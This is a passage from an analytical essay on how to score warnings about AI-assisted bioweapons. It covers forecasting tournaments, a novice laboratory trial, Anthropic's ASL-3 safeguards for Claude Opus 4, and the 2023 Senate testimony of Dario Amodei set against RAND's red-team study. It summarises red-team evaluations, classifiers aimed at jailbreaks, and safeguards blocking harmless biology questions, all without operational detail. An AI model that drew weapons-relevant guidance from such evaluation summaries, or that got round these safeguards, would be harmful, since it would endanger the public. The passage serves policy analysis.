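| 5% | 0.3% |
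| 25%, against 5% with only the internet | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift would slightly more than double the median estimate. When somebody repeats the trial, anyone can compare forecasters' revisions with the ones they said they would make. It is also worth comparing the earlier group's revisions after the virology test with its forecast that the result would quintuple the risk.

The respondents didn't expect dramatic results from a repeat of the trial. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%. That is remarkably close agreement, given that the original trial's four successes among 77 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then. Parry and colleagues describe the narrower range of opinion as a growing consensus,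 and it may be, but people who have all just read the same number tend to give forecasts close to it whether or not it is right.

These forecasters, or others in their profession, had underestimated how soon AI would answer expert questions. The forecasters then overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. Both errors could come from the belief that a model that answers virology questions like an expert can enable a beginner to do expert lab work. Someone who believed this would have expected AI to gain both abilities at the same time, some years later.

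### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

If accurate forecasters agreed about the long-run risk, a minister could simply ask them. The best test so far of whether they agree is the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. In it, 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, answered 172 questions with deadlines from a few years away to the end of the century. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers kept questions about catastrophic pandemics out of the main discussions because written reasons might have been hazardous. Participants gave those probabilities in surveys without explaining them, which was prudent but means that nobody can now examine their reasoning.

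By 2025, 38 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Members of the public did far worse. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

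Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This seriously limits what the tournament can show about biological catastrophe, where no change is also the usual outcome.

The groups differed on AI, where things did change. On four questions about AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. For a gold medal in the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities across the four questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the questions overlap so much that the real weight of evidence is far smaller.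 Experts also expected fast progress in climate technology, but there superforecasters did better. Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and experts were more so.

The institute then checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions was correlated with views of the risks by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The Active Site forecasts show much the same pattern. The 15 respondents with the best scores on 12 questions about the trial initially gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group, and ended at 0.10%. Their estimates were lower, but the difference is small compared with the 200-fold spread of individual answers.

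Neither finding tests whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, because nobody knows the long-run answers yet. They show only that accurate forecasters disagree about the long run as much as everyone else does, so a good record does not help a minister choose between 0.01% and 1%. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and will show whether the people who did well over three years also do well over eight, on subjects such as international health emergencies. That is still far from testing forecasts of rare catastrophes.

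Short-run records are still useful for judging forecasts of laboratory trials. Someone who has forecast several trials well has earned some trust on the next one, and that trial's result feeds into the risk estimate through the tree. But estimating the risk of an epidemic from a trial result still depends on judgement that no forecasting record supports.

### Reciprocal scoring

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts on questions that will never be resolved. Two separate groups of forecasters consider the same question, and each person is scored on how closely they predict the other group's median answer. If a forecaster believes the other group is working hard to find the truth, their best guess at its answer is their own best estimate of the truth. The method therefore gives people a reason to think carefully even without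 an outcome to check against.

Scoring forecasts against another group's median also avoids the Brier score's difficulty in distinguishing small probabilities. If that median is 0.3%, forecasts of 0.3% and 1% can be told apart immediately. Organisers would need to measure the gap as a ratio, though, because it is tiny in percentage points.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative tried a simplified version in 2021 on the question that had stalled the Rees-Pinker bet. In *Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021), forecasters gave their honest beliefs and received no score. A sister question, which was scored, asked them to predict what the crowd's forecast on the first would be on 1 October. The organisers admitted that forecasters could cheat by entering a false belief on the first question to improve their score on the second, and asked them not to. Using separate groups for the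 two questions removes that temptation, because nobody can influence the number they are trying to predict.

A deeper weakness is that the method rewards agreement. If the institute had used it on the Active Site trial, and both groups had a median forecast of 27% for novices with AI, a forecaster who said 27% would have had a perfect score. One who said 5%, almost exactly the true figure, would have had a squared error of 0.048 and a reason not to dissent next time. Scoring against the actual result would have reversed their ranking.

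Reciprocal scoring therefore gives forecasters a reason to ignore unusual knowledge unless the other group is likely to have it too. The method works when the groups make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but fails when they share one. Forecasters shared an error about when AI would pass the virology test and another about how much AI would help novices. For the yearly risk of an epidemic, the main worry is a shared error, because the experts read the same papers and meet at the same workshops, and reciprocal scoring can't reveal it. It can reveal carelessness, such as a forecaster giving 10% without being able to explain why when every well-informed group says less than 1%.

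## Crediting a warning that changed what developers did

A warning may have done some good by leading a developer to take precautions, even if nobody can say whose forecast of an epidemic was right. People who claim credit for this tend to merge two claims that need separate evidence. One is that the developer acted differently because of the warning, and the other is that the warning was right. For example, predictions that the year-2000 bug would cause a collapse were influential but wrong. An accurate warning from a virologist can also have no influence because nobody at the company reads it.

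### Why a precaution does not confirm the warning

People who issue warnings sometimes cite a developer's new safeguards as proof that the danger was real, but this can count the same evidence twice. For example, the minister's estimate of the chance that a new model gives novices substantial help rises from 20% to 50% after one alarming trial. A biosecurity group then issues a warning because of that result, and the developer adds safeguards after reading the same result. In this example, the developer adds safeguards after 90% of alarming results and 10% of reassuring ones.

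The minister's estimate should stay at 50%, because the developer was 90% likely to act on that result whether it was correct or misleading. Counting the safeguards as independent evidence would raise the estimate to 74%, which would be justified only if the developer had acted on a separate, equally reliable trial. So the minister should ask what evidence the developer had that the warner did not.

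Safeguards are also weak evidence if the developer acts on slight suspicion. If a company adds them whenever it sees at least a 10% chance of danger, their presence shows only that it put the chance at 10% or higher.

### How to establish influence

A warning's influence depends on what the developer would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Political scientists who study single events use process tracing, looking for the traces that a suspected cause should have left. Stephen Van Evera named two of its tests. A hoop test checks for evidence that must be present if the explanation is true, so the explanation fails if that evidence is missing. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be hard to explain any other way.

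The table shows what each does to the confidence of someone who starts at 50%. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Chance of the evidence if the warning mattered | Chance if it did not | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking-gun test | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

Most claims of influence pass only hoop tests, which a claim must pass to be true but which add little support when passed. An example is "We briefed the company in March and it acted in May." The briefing had to come before the action to influence it, but that order is weak evidence that it did.

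Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne proposed for judging public programmes, suits changes with many causes. The evaluator writes down each link in the chain from the programme to the result, collects evidence for each link, and looks for other explanations. The usual conclusion is that the programme contributed to the result, not that it was the only cause.

### The ASL-3 activation

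In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including classifiers that block dangerous biological requests and more than 100 security controls to stop people stealing the model's weights.

Anthropic had defined such levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, modelling them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for the ASL-3 safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). These were to apply once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

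Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, was below the threshold, though it had improved somewhat on weapons-related test tasks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the model had been shown to need it. The company wanted to have the protections ready in advance and to get practice running them.

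It then tested Opus 4. Anthropic reported mixed results, some of which are these:

| Test | Outside body involved | Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day weapons-planning trial | Deloitte graded it | 2.53 times the score without the model | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 |
| Two long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop them | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules the danger out; above 0.8 rules it in |
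| Weapons knowledge questions | Deloitte wrote them | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Getting DNA orders past screening | SecureBio designed it | Never completed the whole task | One complete success |
| Three days of expert questioning | Deloitte | Substantially more risk at some steps, but critical errors | None fixed |

Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out" that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The phrase comes from rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model is safely below a threshold, while rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has crossed it. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need trials with people. Anthropic therefore meant that its evidence was too weak to show that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

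Anthropic does not claim that Opus 4 was above the threshold. The planning trial shows why the company could be unable to tell whether it was above or below. Each group had only eight to ten people, and their average scores were 63% and 25%, each with a 13-point margin. At the ends of those margins, the ratio between the scores could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that runs from acceptable to alarming.

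The phrase also gives no probability. A company that wants to be 95% sure a model is safe would use the same words whether it thought the chance of danger was 6% or 60%. It also doesn't indicate whether anyone would try to build a weapon. Anthropic wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the possibility of AI helping individuals in this way was "not yet empirically established".

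People soon strengthened the claim. On launch day, the critic who wrote the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* said evaluators had "found it may be able to assist novices in building bioweapons", when they had only been unable to rule this out. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) started from the decision and asked the better question of whether such tests measure the real danger at all.

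Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* left open the possibility of removing the protections after more testing, but by February 2026 the company had extended them to four newer models. These extensions mostly follow from the first decision, so they are not four more confirmations. Anthropic requires ASL-3 for any model with general abilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, and it did not repeat the planning trial on Opus 4.6. The company also still reported "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4.

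### Did outside warnings cause it?

The claim to test is that outside warnings about AI and biology led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 when it did. It passes the hoop tests. Before the decision, the company had consulted biosecurity specialists at Deloitte and SecureBio and attended an expert meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The safeguards also match the danger described in the warnings, since the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. But Anthropic would have consulted the same people if it had become worried on its own.

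The design of Anthropic's safeguards is stronger evidence that the advisers had influence. The advisers stressed that AI would contribute mainly by helping with long processes that need repeated questions. Anthropic designed its protections accordingly, concentrating on "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards, rather than on single facts that anyone can look up. The advisers probably shaped the form of the safeguards, even if they did not cause the decision to have any.

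The best evidence about causes comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later joined Anthropic to work on its own. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them, and that it helped busy teams with other priorities to cooperate. Karnofsky is judging a policy he helped to invent, but he also admits he is "pretty uncertain" whether this goal was worth the energy it took, which someone seeking only credit would have left out.

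A contribution analysis would set out the chain like this:

| Link | Evidence for it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders persuade Anthropic to tie safeguards to abilities | Karnofsky's account of the work with METR | Anthropic was already worried about biology in 2023 |
| The policy leads staff to build classifiers | Karnofsky's account from inside the company | Research on jailbreaks is useful for other reasons |
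| Outside testers find Opus 4 close to the threshold | Published scores | Anthropic's own automated tests also showed improvement |
| The policy then triggers ASL-3 | The company's stated rule | It had decided after Sonnet 3.7 to protect the next model anyway |

Credit for the last step is hard to assign because Anthropic describes the upgrade both as required when it can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold, and as something the policy "allows" when the company wants to be cautious. If the upgrade was required, the credit belongs mostly to whoever shaped the policy in 2023, but if it was optional, more of it belongs to whoever persuaded the company in 2025.

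Comparing Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, which was released at the same time without ASL-3, doesn't help much. Sonnet 4's lower score in the planning trial, 1.70 times the control group's, would explain the difference in safeguards. But so would the plan made after Sonnet 3.7, which covered only the next most advanced model and would have left Sonnet 4 out whatever the tests found.

Anthropic has withheld its detailed account of how an attack might happen, some thresholds and results, and the names of testers who told it that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from earlier models. It has published no dated record of anyone in charge changing their mind after a particular warning. The documents support the claim that outsiders as a group contributed to the activation through the policy, the tests and the design of the safeguards, but not that any single warner caused it.

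Without the outsiders' warnings, Anthropic might have added the same protections later. In July 2025 OpenAI added biology safeguards to its ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution, which suggests the delay might have been short. But OpenAI had heard the same warnings and seen Anthropic's example, so its decision doesn't show what a developer would do without either.

### Calculating the credit

Suppose a warning raises the chance that a developer adopts a safeguard from 40% to 70%, and the safeguard cuts the yearly risk of an epidemic by one percentage point. The warning earns 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 of a point for each year the safeguard stays in place. (All the numbers in this example are invented, except the death toll.)

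The credit depends heavily on how long the developer would have taken to adopt the safeguard without the warning. If a developer that did not adopt it at once would have done so six months later, the warning earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of a point in total. If the developer would never have adopted it, the warning can earn credit for years. Anthropic's safeguards might last, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company has promised to keep at least ASL-3 protections at its biological thresholds whatever its competitors do.

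The score should also include the warning's share of any harm the safeguard does. If the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's model, each percentage point of annual risk amounts to 25,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose the safeguard also blocks legitimate research that would have saved 2,000 lives a year. The warning is responsible for 30% of both the lives saved and the lives lost. To allow for false alarms, the table counts the lives saved only if the threat is real, but counts the lives lost either way.

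| Situation | Benefit | Cost | Net credit, in expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat certainly real, no adoption otherwise | 7,500 | 600 | 6,900 a year |
| Threat certainly real, adoption six months later anyway | 3,750 | 300 | 3,450 once |
| 20% chance that the threat is real, no adoption otherwise | 1,500 | 600 | 900 a year |
| 5% chance that the threat is real, no adoption otherwise | 375 | 600 | −225 a year |

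The safeguard's break-even point is an 8% chance that the threat is real, and the warning's influence doesn't change that figure. More influence increases both the credit for a good warning and the penalty for a bad one, so it can't substitute for being right.

The one-point reduction is generous to the warner because it roughly equals the entire yearly risk in Righetti's scenario with AI coaching, and one company's safeguards can't remove all of that risk while attackers can use other models. If the true reduction were 0.05 of a point, or 1,250 lives a year, the safeguard would do net harm even if the threat were certainly real.

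Nobody has published a measure of the safeguards' actual drawbacks, but there is some evidence. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist new jailbreaks, the share of harmless questions it blocked in one advanced biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought better training data could reduce this. It also exempts some users it has vetted, including up to 10,000 at one large life sciences company. In February 2026, a few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting government staff with security clearances. The safeguards therefore probably hinder small laboratories without exemptions the most. Karnofsky adds that the policy's focus on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from ordinary security work within the company.

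A false alarm can also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. If it cut that warning's effect from 30 percentage points to 20, and the threat was real, the expected loss would rise by 2,500 lives a year.

### Interests and shared credit

Sceptics object that developers have commercial reasons to stress danger, since calling a model dangerous advertises its power and strict standards may burden smaller competitors. Adopting safeguards has more drawbacks than talking about danger, because classifiers use computing power and annoy paying customers, but a company might still accept those drawbacks for the publicity. That would change what the company would have done without the warning, though not how much the safeguard reduces the risk. If publicity alone made adoption 60% likely, a warning that raised it to 70% would earn a third of the credit in the example.

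Both sides can cite the activation as evidence. Earlier in May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model weights against sophisticated insiders. A company might do that to look strict with less effort, or because it had found its original standard unworkable. Karnofsky thinks stopping employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

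Another objection is that the advisers are not independent. Deloitte sells consulting services, and an adviser who wants more work may be tempted to find either a danger that justifies more testing or reassurance that lets the client launch. Donors overlap too. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded SecureBio. Common funding makes the advisers' agreement less informative, though it doesn't make them wrong. Three advisers who each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 give a combined ratio of 8 if their judgements are independent, but only 2 if all three are repeating one shared opinion.

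The best reply is that the advisers' test results did not all point the same way. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on Deloitte's knowledge questions, and no model completed the task in SecureBio's screening test. Deloitte also judged that Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to increase harm. Advisers who were simply selling alarm would probably have reported more uniform results. Developers should still publish what they pay each adviser, and scorers should treat advisers with the same funder as one source unless they ran separate tests.

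Several warners may also claim the same change. Suppose either of two groups alone would raise the chance of adoption from 40% to 60%, and both together raise it to 70%. If each group claims what it would have achieved alone, the claims add up to 40 points, although the chance rose by only 30. If each claims only the points that would be lost without it, the claims add up to 20. The economist Lloyd Shapley's method averages each group's contribution over every order in which the groups could have arrived. Each group adds 20 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so each gets 15, and the total matches the 30-point rise.

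A donor deciding whether to keep funding the second group should use the 10, which is what would be lost if the funding stopped, rather than the 15, which is for dividing credit.

For Opus 4, METR, SecureBio, Deloitte, the experts at the Frontier Model Forum's meeting and Anthropic's own staff could all claim credit, but no published figures would let anyone divide it among them. Developers could provide such figures by asking their decision-makers to record privately, before and after each outside briefing, how likely they are to adopt the safeguard. The company could publish the numbers later. A claim that a warning raised the likelihood from 40% to 70% would then rest on a record made at the time.

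## One 2023 warning scored by every method

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026, and enough has happened since the warning to try every method on it.

### What Amodei said

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei extrapolated from the AI systems of the day to those he expected in two to three years. He saw a "substantial risk" that they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" of producing a biological weapon "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The missing pieces were steps that need specialist knowledge and can't be learned from Google or textbooks. He wrote that this could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for a large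 attack, but he did not predict that anyone would attack.

He was less careful when he spoke at the hearing. The record, U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he left out the condition when he summarised his testimony, and spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He later called the biological risks "likely" within two to three years. When Senator Hawley asked for recommendations, he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with "some chance of 2024". The Washington Times (2023) reported the same day that Anthropic was warning that AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", presenting as certain what his written testimony had called a substantial risk.

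The written sentence is the fairest one to score, because Amodei had time to choose the words. It contains separate claims that need separate tests:

| Claim | A version that someone could check | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | By the end of July 2026, an AI model with its safeguards off can supply all the specialist knowledge needed to make a biological weapon | "Substantial risk" in writing, "likely" aloud |
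| Practical help | In a controlled trial, novices do much better at the laboratory work with such a model than with only the internet | None; the testimony only implies this claim |
| More potential attackers | Several times as many people are able to carry out a large-scale attack | None; Amodei wrote "could" |

The condition about guardrails is easier to handle than the "unless" in the Graham-Talent prediction. Nobody could rerun 2008 to 2013 without decisive action, but developers can switch off a model's safeguards and test what it does. A scorer can therefore check the claim about the model's abilities even though Anthropic did add guardrails.

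Assigning a probability is harder. If "substantial risk" meant 20%, the ability claim gets a Brier score of 0.64 if it came true and 0.04 if it did not. If it meant 75%, which is Kent's figure for "probable" and a fair reading of "likely", the scores are 0.06 and 0.56. Lower scores are better, so under the 20% reading Amodei scores worse if the claim came true. He could say what number he had in mind, but he would now be answering after seeing the results.

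No neutral party has ruled on the outcome either. *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, a question on a play-money prediction market, quotes the testimony and runs to the end of 2026. In October 2025, traders put the chance at 64%. The best proof of a Yes would be a working plan, which nobody should publish. If a scorer thinks there is a 60% chance that the ability claim came true, a 75% forecast has an expected score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

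### What Amodei and Anthropic have said since

Anthropic first revisited the forecast in October 2024, in *The case for targeted regulation*. It recalled warning that its models "might pose real risks" within two to three years, and judged that it was now "substantially closer" to such risks. The warning it recalled is milder than the testimony, since a model can pose a real risk without coming close to supplying every missing step. The company also wrote that a leading model's advantage over existing software and internet tools was "still relatively small", though growing rapidly.

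By September 2025, Anthropic had results from trials in which people planned an attack on paper, and it described these as clearer warning signs. It also placed the subject among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and admitted that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, writing that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could take someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of making a weapon. This statement, made six months before the deadline, is close to the ability claim. He added that, as of mid-2025, models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

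The second statement is doubtful. Anthropic's published figure of about 2.5 compares experts' scores for written plans, and a plan with twice the score does not have twice the chance of working. The Active Site trial, published the following month, tested models from mid-2025 in a real laboratory. Its main result is modest evidence against a doubling and stronger evidence against a tripling.

In June 2026, weeks before the spoken forecast's three-year limit, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks to computer security had arrived and that biological risks "may soon follow". If the biological risks had not yet arrived, the spoken forecast, which called them likely within two to three years, was behind schedule. But he may have meant visible harm, while the written forecast concerned only what the models could do.

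Critics have mostly challenged the warning's assumptions rather than its date. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people do not want to do it, he said, and "they're busy". Amodei partly agrees, and calls the gap between what a model makes possible and what bad actors choose to do the best objection to his view. A biological attack takes months, may infect the attacker and doesn't suit the fantasies of most violent people. He still thinks it reckless to rely on this lack of motive, because one person with the motive could be enough.

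### The verdicts

**Years without an attack** cannot test this warning, because Amodei forecast an ability rather than an attack. Even readers who inferred that the yearly risk of an attack would climb can learn almost nothing from four years without one. Amodei has also written that he would bet against attacks starting the moment they become widely possible. He sees a serious risk of a major attack over "a few years", so the absence of one will begin to count against that later forecast only around 2030.

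**Near misses** give the warning little support. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked "bad actors", a phrase that also covered cyberattackers. The people in the September 2026 biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic could not tell whether their research was legitimate. Amodei's testimony was about people without such training, so even proof that one of the five projects served a weapons programme would not be evidence about novices. Attacks outside biology support the warning slightly more, because they show that some malicious people, including criminals and state hackers, do use AI models.

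**Unpublished evidence** justified only a small change of mind in 2023. Amodei described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He said the officials he had already briefed all found the results disquieting, but they were reacting to the same results, so they are not a second source.

He did publish the other half of the argument, the pace of progress. The number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and better algorithms were doubling efficiency each year. Together these multiply to about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over the two to three years. The testimony doesn't connect any point in that range to a particular ability in biology. Without the 2023 test scores, an outsider could see that the models would improve a great deal, but not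 how much they needed to improve for the warning to come true.

**Capability tests** bear most directly on the warning, and they support some of its claims more than others. OpenAI's o3 beat most specialist virologists at troubleshooting questions by April 2025, 21 months after the hearing. That supports the ability claim, although "all the missing pieces" is a much higher bar. In February 2026 no model could reliably complete SecureBio's test of getting DNA orders past screening, so at least one published piece was still missing. In the second half of 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. If that is correct, the ability claim came true on time or a little late, but the person who made the warning leads Anthropic.

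The practical claim has done worse. The Active Site trial found no significant help from AI, and Transformer reported that in exercises by Google and Anthropic, models sped up experts but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. In a small laboratory trial Anthropic ran in 2024, everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, and the company took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many believed. The much larger Active Site trial suggests otherwise, since few of its novices finished the harder core tasks.

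Compared with other **forecasts**, Amodei's was better on timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's questions after 2030, and so gave it less than a 50% chance of happening by mid-2026. An AI that fills in every missing step could presumably match the virologists too, so anyone who gave the first a 75% chance by mid-2026 must have given the second at least 75%. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore at least 1.5 in Amodei's favour, and probably a good deal more. He had an advantage because his company was building the systems and knew its own plans. Anyone who read his testimony as a forecast of practical help by 2025 made the same mistake as the experts who overestimated the Active Site results.

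**Influence on developers** is hard to credit to the testimony. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy two months later and activated ASL-3 in May 2025, but Amodei ran the company, and the same belief motivated both the testimony and the safeguards. He says the biology classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, which suggests he believed his warning but doesn't show that it was correct. There is no dated record of another developer changing course because of the hearing.

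Congress did less than the developers did. In 2023, Amodei asked it to consider mandatory tests before release. By his 2026 account, Anthropic then concluded that transparency laws were the right approach for the time, because rules written too early might miss the real dangers. He now wants binding tests again. In June 2026, he signed a letter with the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft AI asking Congress for screening of synthetic materials that could be used for bioweapons, Fortune (2026) reported.

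| Method | Verdict on the 2023 warning | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Clear date and a checkable ability, but no number | "Substantial risk" could mean 20% or 75% |
| Years without an attack | No verdict | Amodei forecast no attack |
| Near misses | No known case of a novice stopped with AI help | Nobody knows how many attempts reviewers miss |
| Unpublished evidence | Justified a small change of mind in 2023 | The scores are still unpublished |
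| Capability tests | Ability: largely right, roughly on time. Practical help: not shown | The main trial was small and used mid-2025 models |
| Forecasts | Better on timing than most experts | One forecast, by someone with inside knowledge |
| Influence on developers | Anthropic acted on the same belief; no proof that others followed the testimony | The testimony and the policy had the same author |

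### Why the verdicts differ

The verdicts differ mostly because the methods test different claims. Averaging the verdicts into "half right" hides the useful finding that the knowledge arrived before the practical help did.

Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1 does conflict with the only large laboratory trial. The judgement implies that the model gives practical help to people with basic training, and the trial found no significant sign of such help. The models are about a year apart, so both may be correct for their dates. A company choosing safeguards should also act on a moderate chance of danger, while a scorer needs something closer to proof before marking a forecast as true. A trial with 2026 models and enough participants would settle more of this than further argument about the testimony.

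The influence verdict raises a separate problem. The forecast applied only if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place, and Amodei was one of the few people who could decide whether that happened. Scorers usually void a conditional forecast when its condition fails, so a forecaster in his position could void an embarrassing forecast by putting guardrails in place. Testing models with the safeguards off avoids this problem for the claim about ability, but not for the claim about more potential attackers, because the number of people who could mount an attack depends on which models they can actually use. The relevant evidence for that second claim is open-weight models without lasting guardrails. Amodei told senators in 2023 that he worried about where such releases were heading.

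### A sceptical statement under the same rule

According to Amodei, sceptics in 2023 said that all the necessary information was already on Google and that AI models added nothing. He names none of them, and an opponent's summary is a poor specimen to score. (The virology test had refuted it as a claim about knowledge by April 2025.)

Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation made a more careful statement in January 2024. They had asked small teams to play attackers and write plans, some with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and some with only the internet. Expert graders found "no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans". Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond the capability frontier of LLMs as assistive tools". They were not committed sceptics of such warnings, and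 Amodei's testimony cites RAND's own chief executive, Jason Matheny, as having raised similar concerns with the Senate.

| Method | Verdict on RAND's statement | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Clear date ("currently") and a measured result | "Beyond the capability frontier" is stronger than "no significant difference" |
| Years without an attack | No verdict | The statement forecast nothing about attacks |
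| Near misses | No verdict | The known cases involve much newer models |
| Unpublished evidence | Better than the testimony, because RAND published its design and results | It did not name the models |
| Capability tests | Probably right for 2023 models; out of date for planning by May 2025 | Few teams, so it could have missed a real effect |
| Forecasts | No forecast; the researchers called it "prudent to monitor" later models | Readers may have treated it as a forecast |
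| Influence on developers | No record that any developer relaxed its precautions | Nobody has looked for one |

The best support for RAND's statement comes from Anthropic, Amodei's own company. Nine months after RAND published, Anthropic still called the advantage over internet tools relatively small, and its 2024 laboratory trial found no evidence that Claude helped. Anthropic also provided the best evidence that the statement no longer held. Sixteen months after RAND published, its planning trial with Claude Opus 4 used a similar design and found a large difference. By late 2025, citing RAND as proof that chatbots do not help with planning was as wrong as citing Amodei as having predicted an attack.

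Amodei and the RAND researchers hardly disagreed about the models of 2023. Amodei told the Senate that AI could fill in some steps "incompletely and unreliably", and a comparison of a few teams could easily miss that kind of help. But Amodei extrapolated to future models, which RAND's researchers declined to do, and his extrapolation proved the better guide on knowledge and planning.

Neither statement should have changed the minister's estimate much at the time. If she began 20% confident that a new model gives novices substantial help, a warning like Amodei's would raise her to 27% under the assumptions in the earlier example of selective announcements. If a study of RAND's size would detect a real effect a third of the time and report a false one 5% of the time, its null result is about 1.4 times as likely when there is no effect as when there is one (0.95 divided by 0.67). That result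 would lower her estimate to about 21%.
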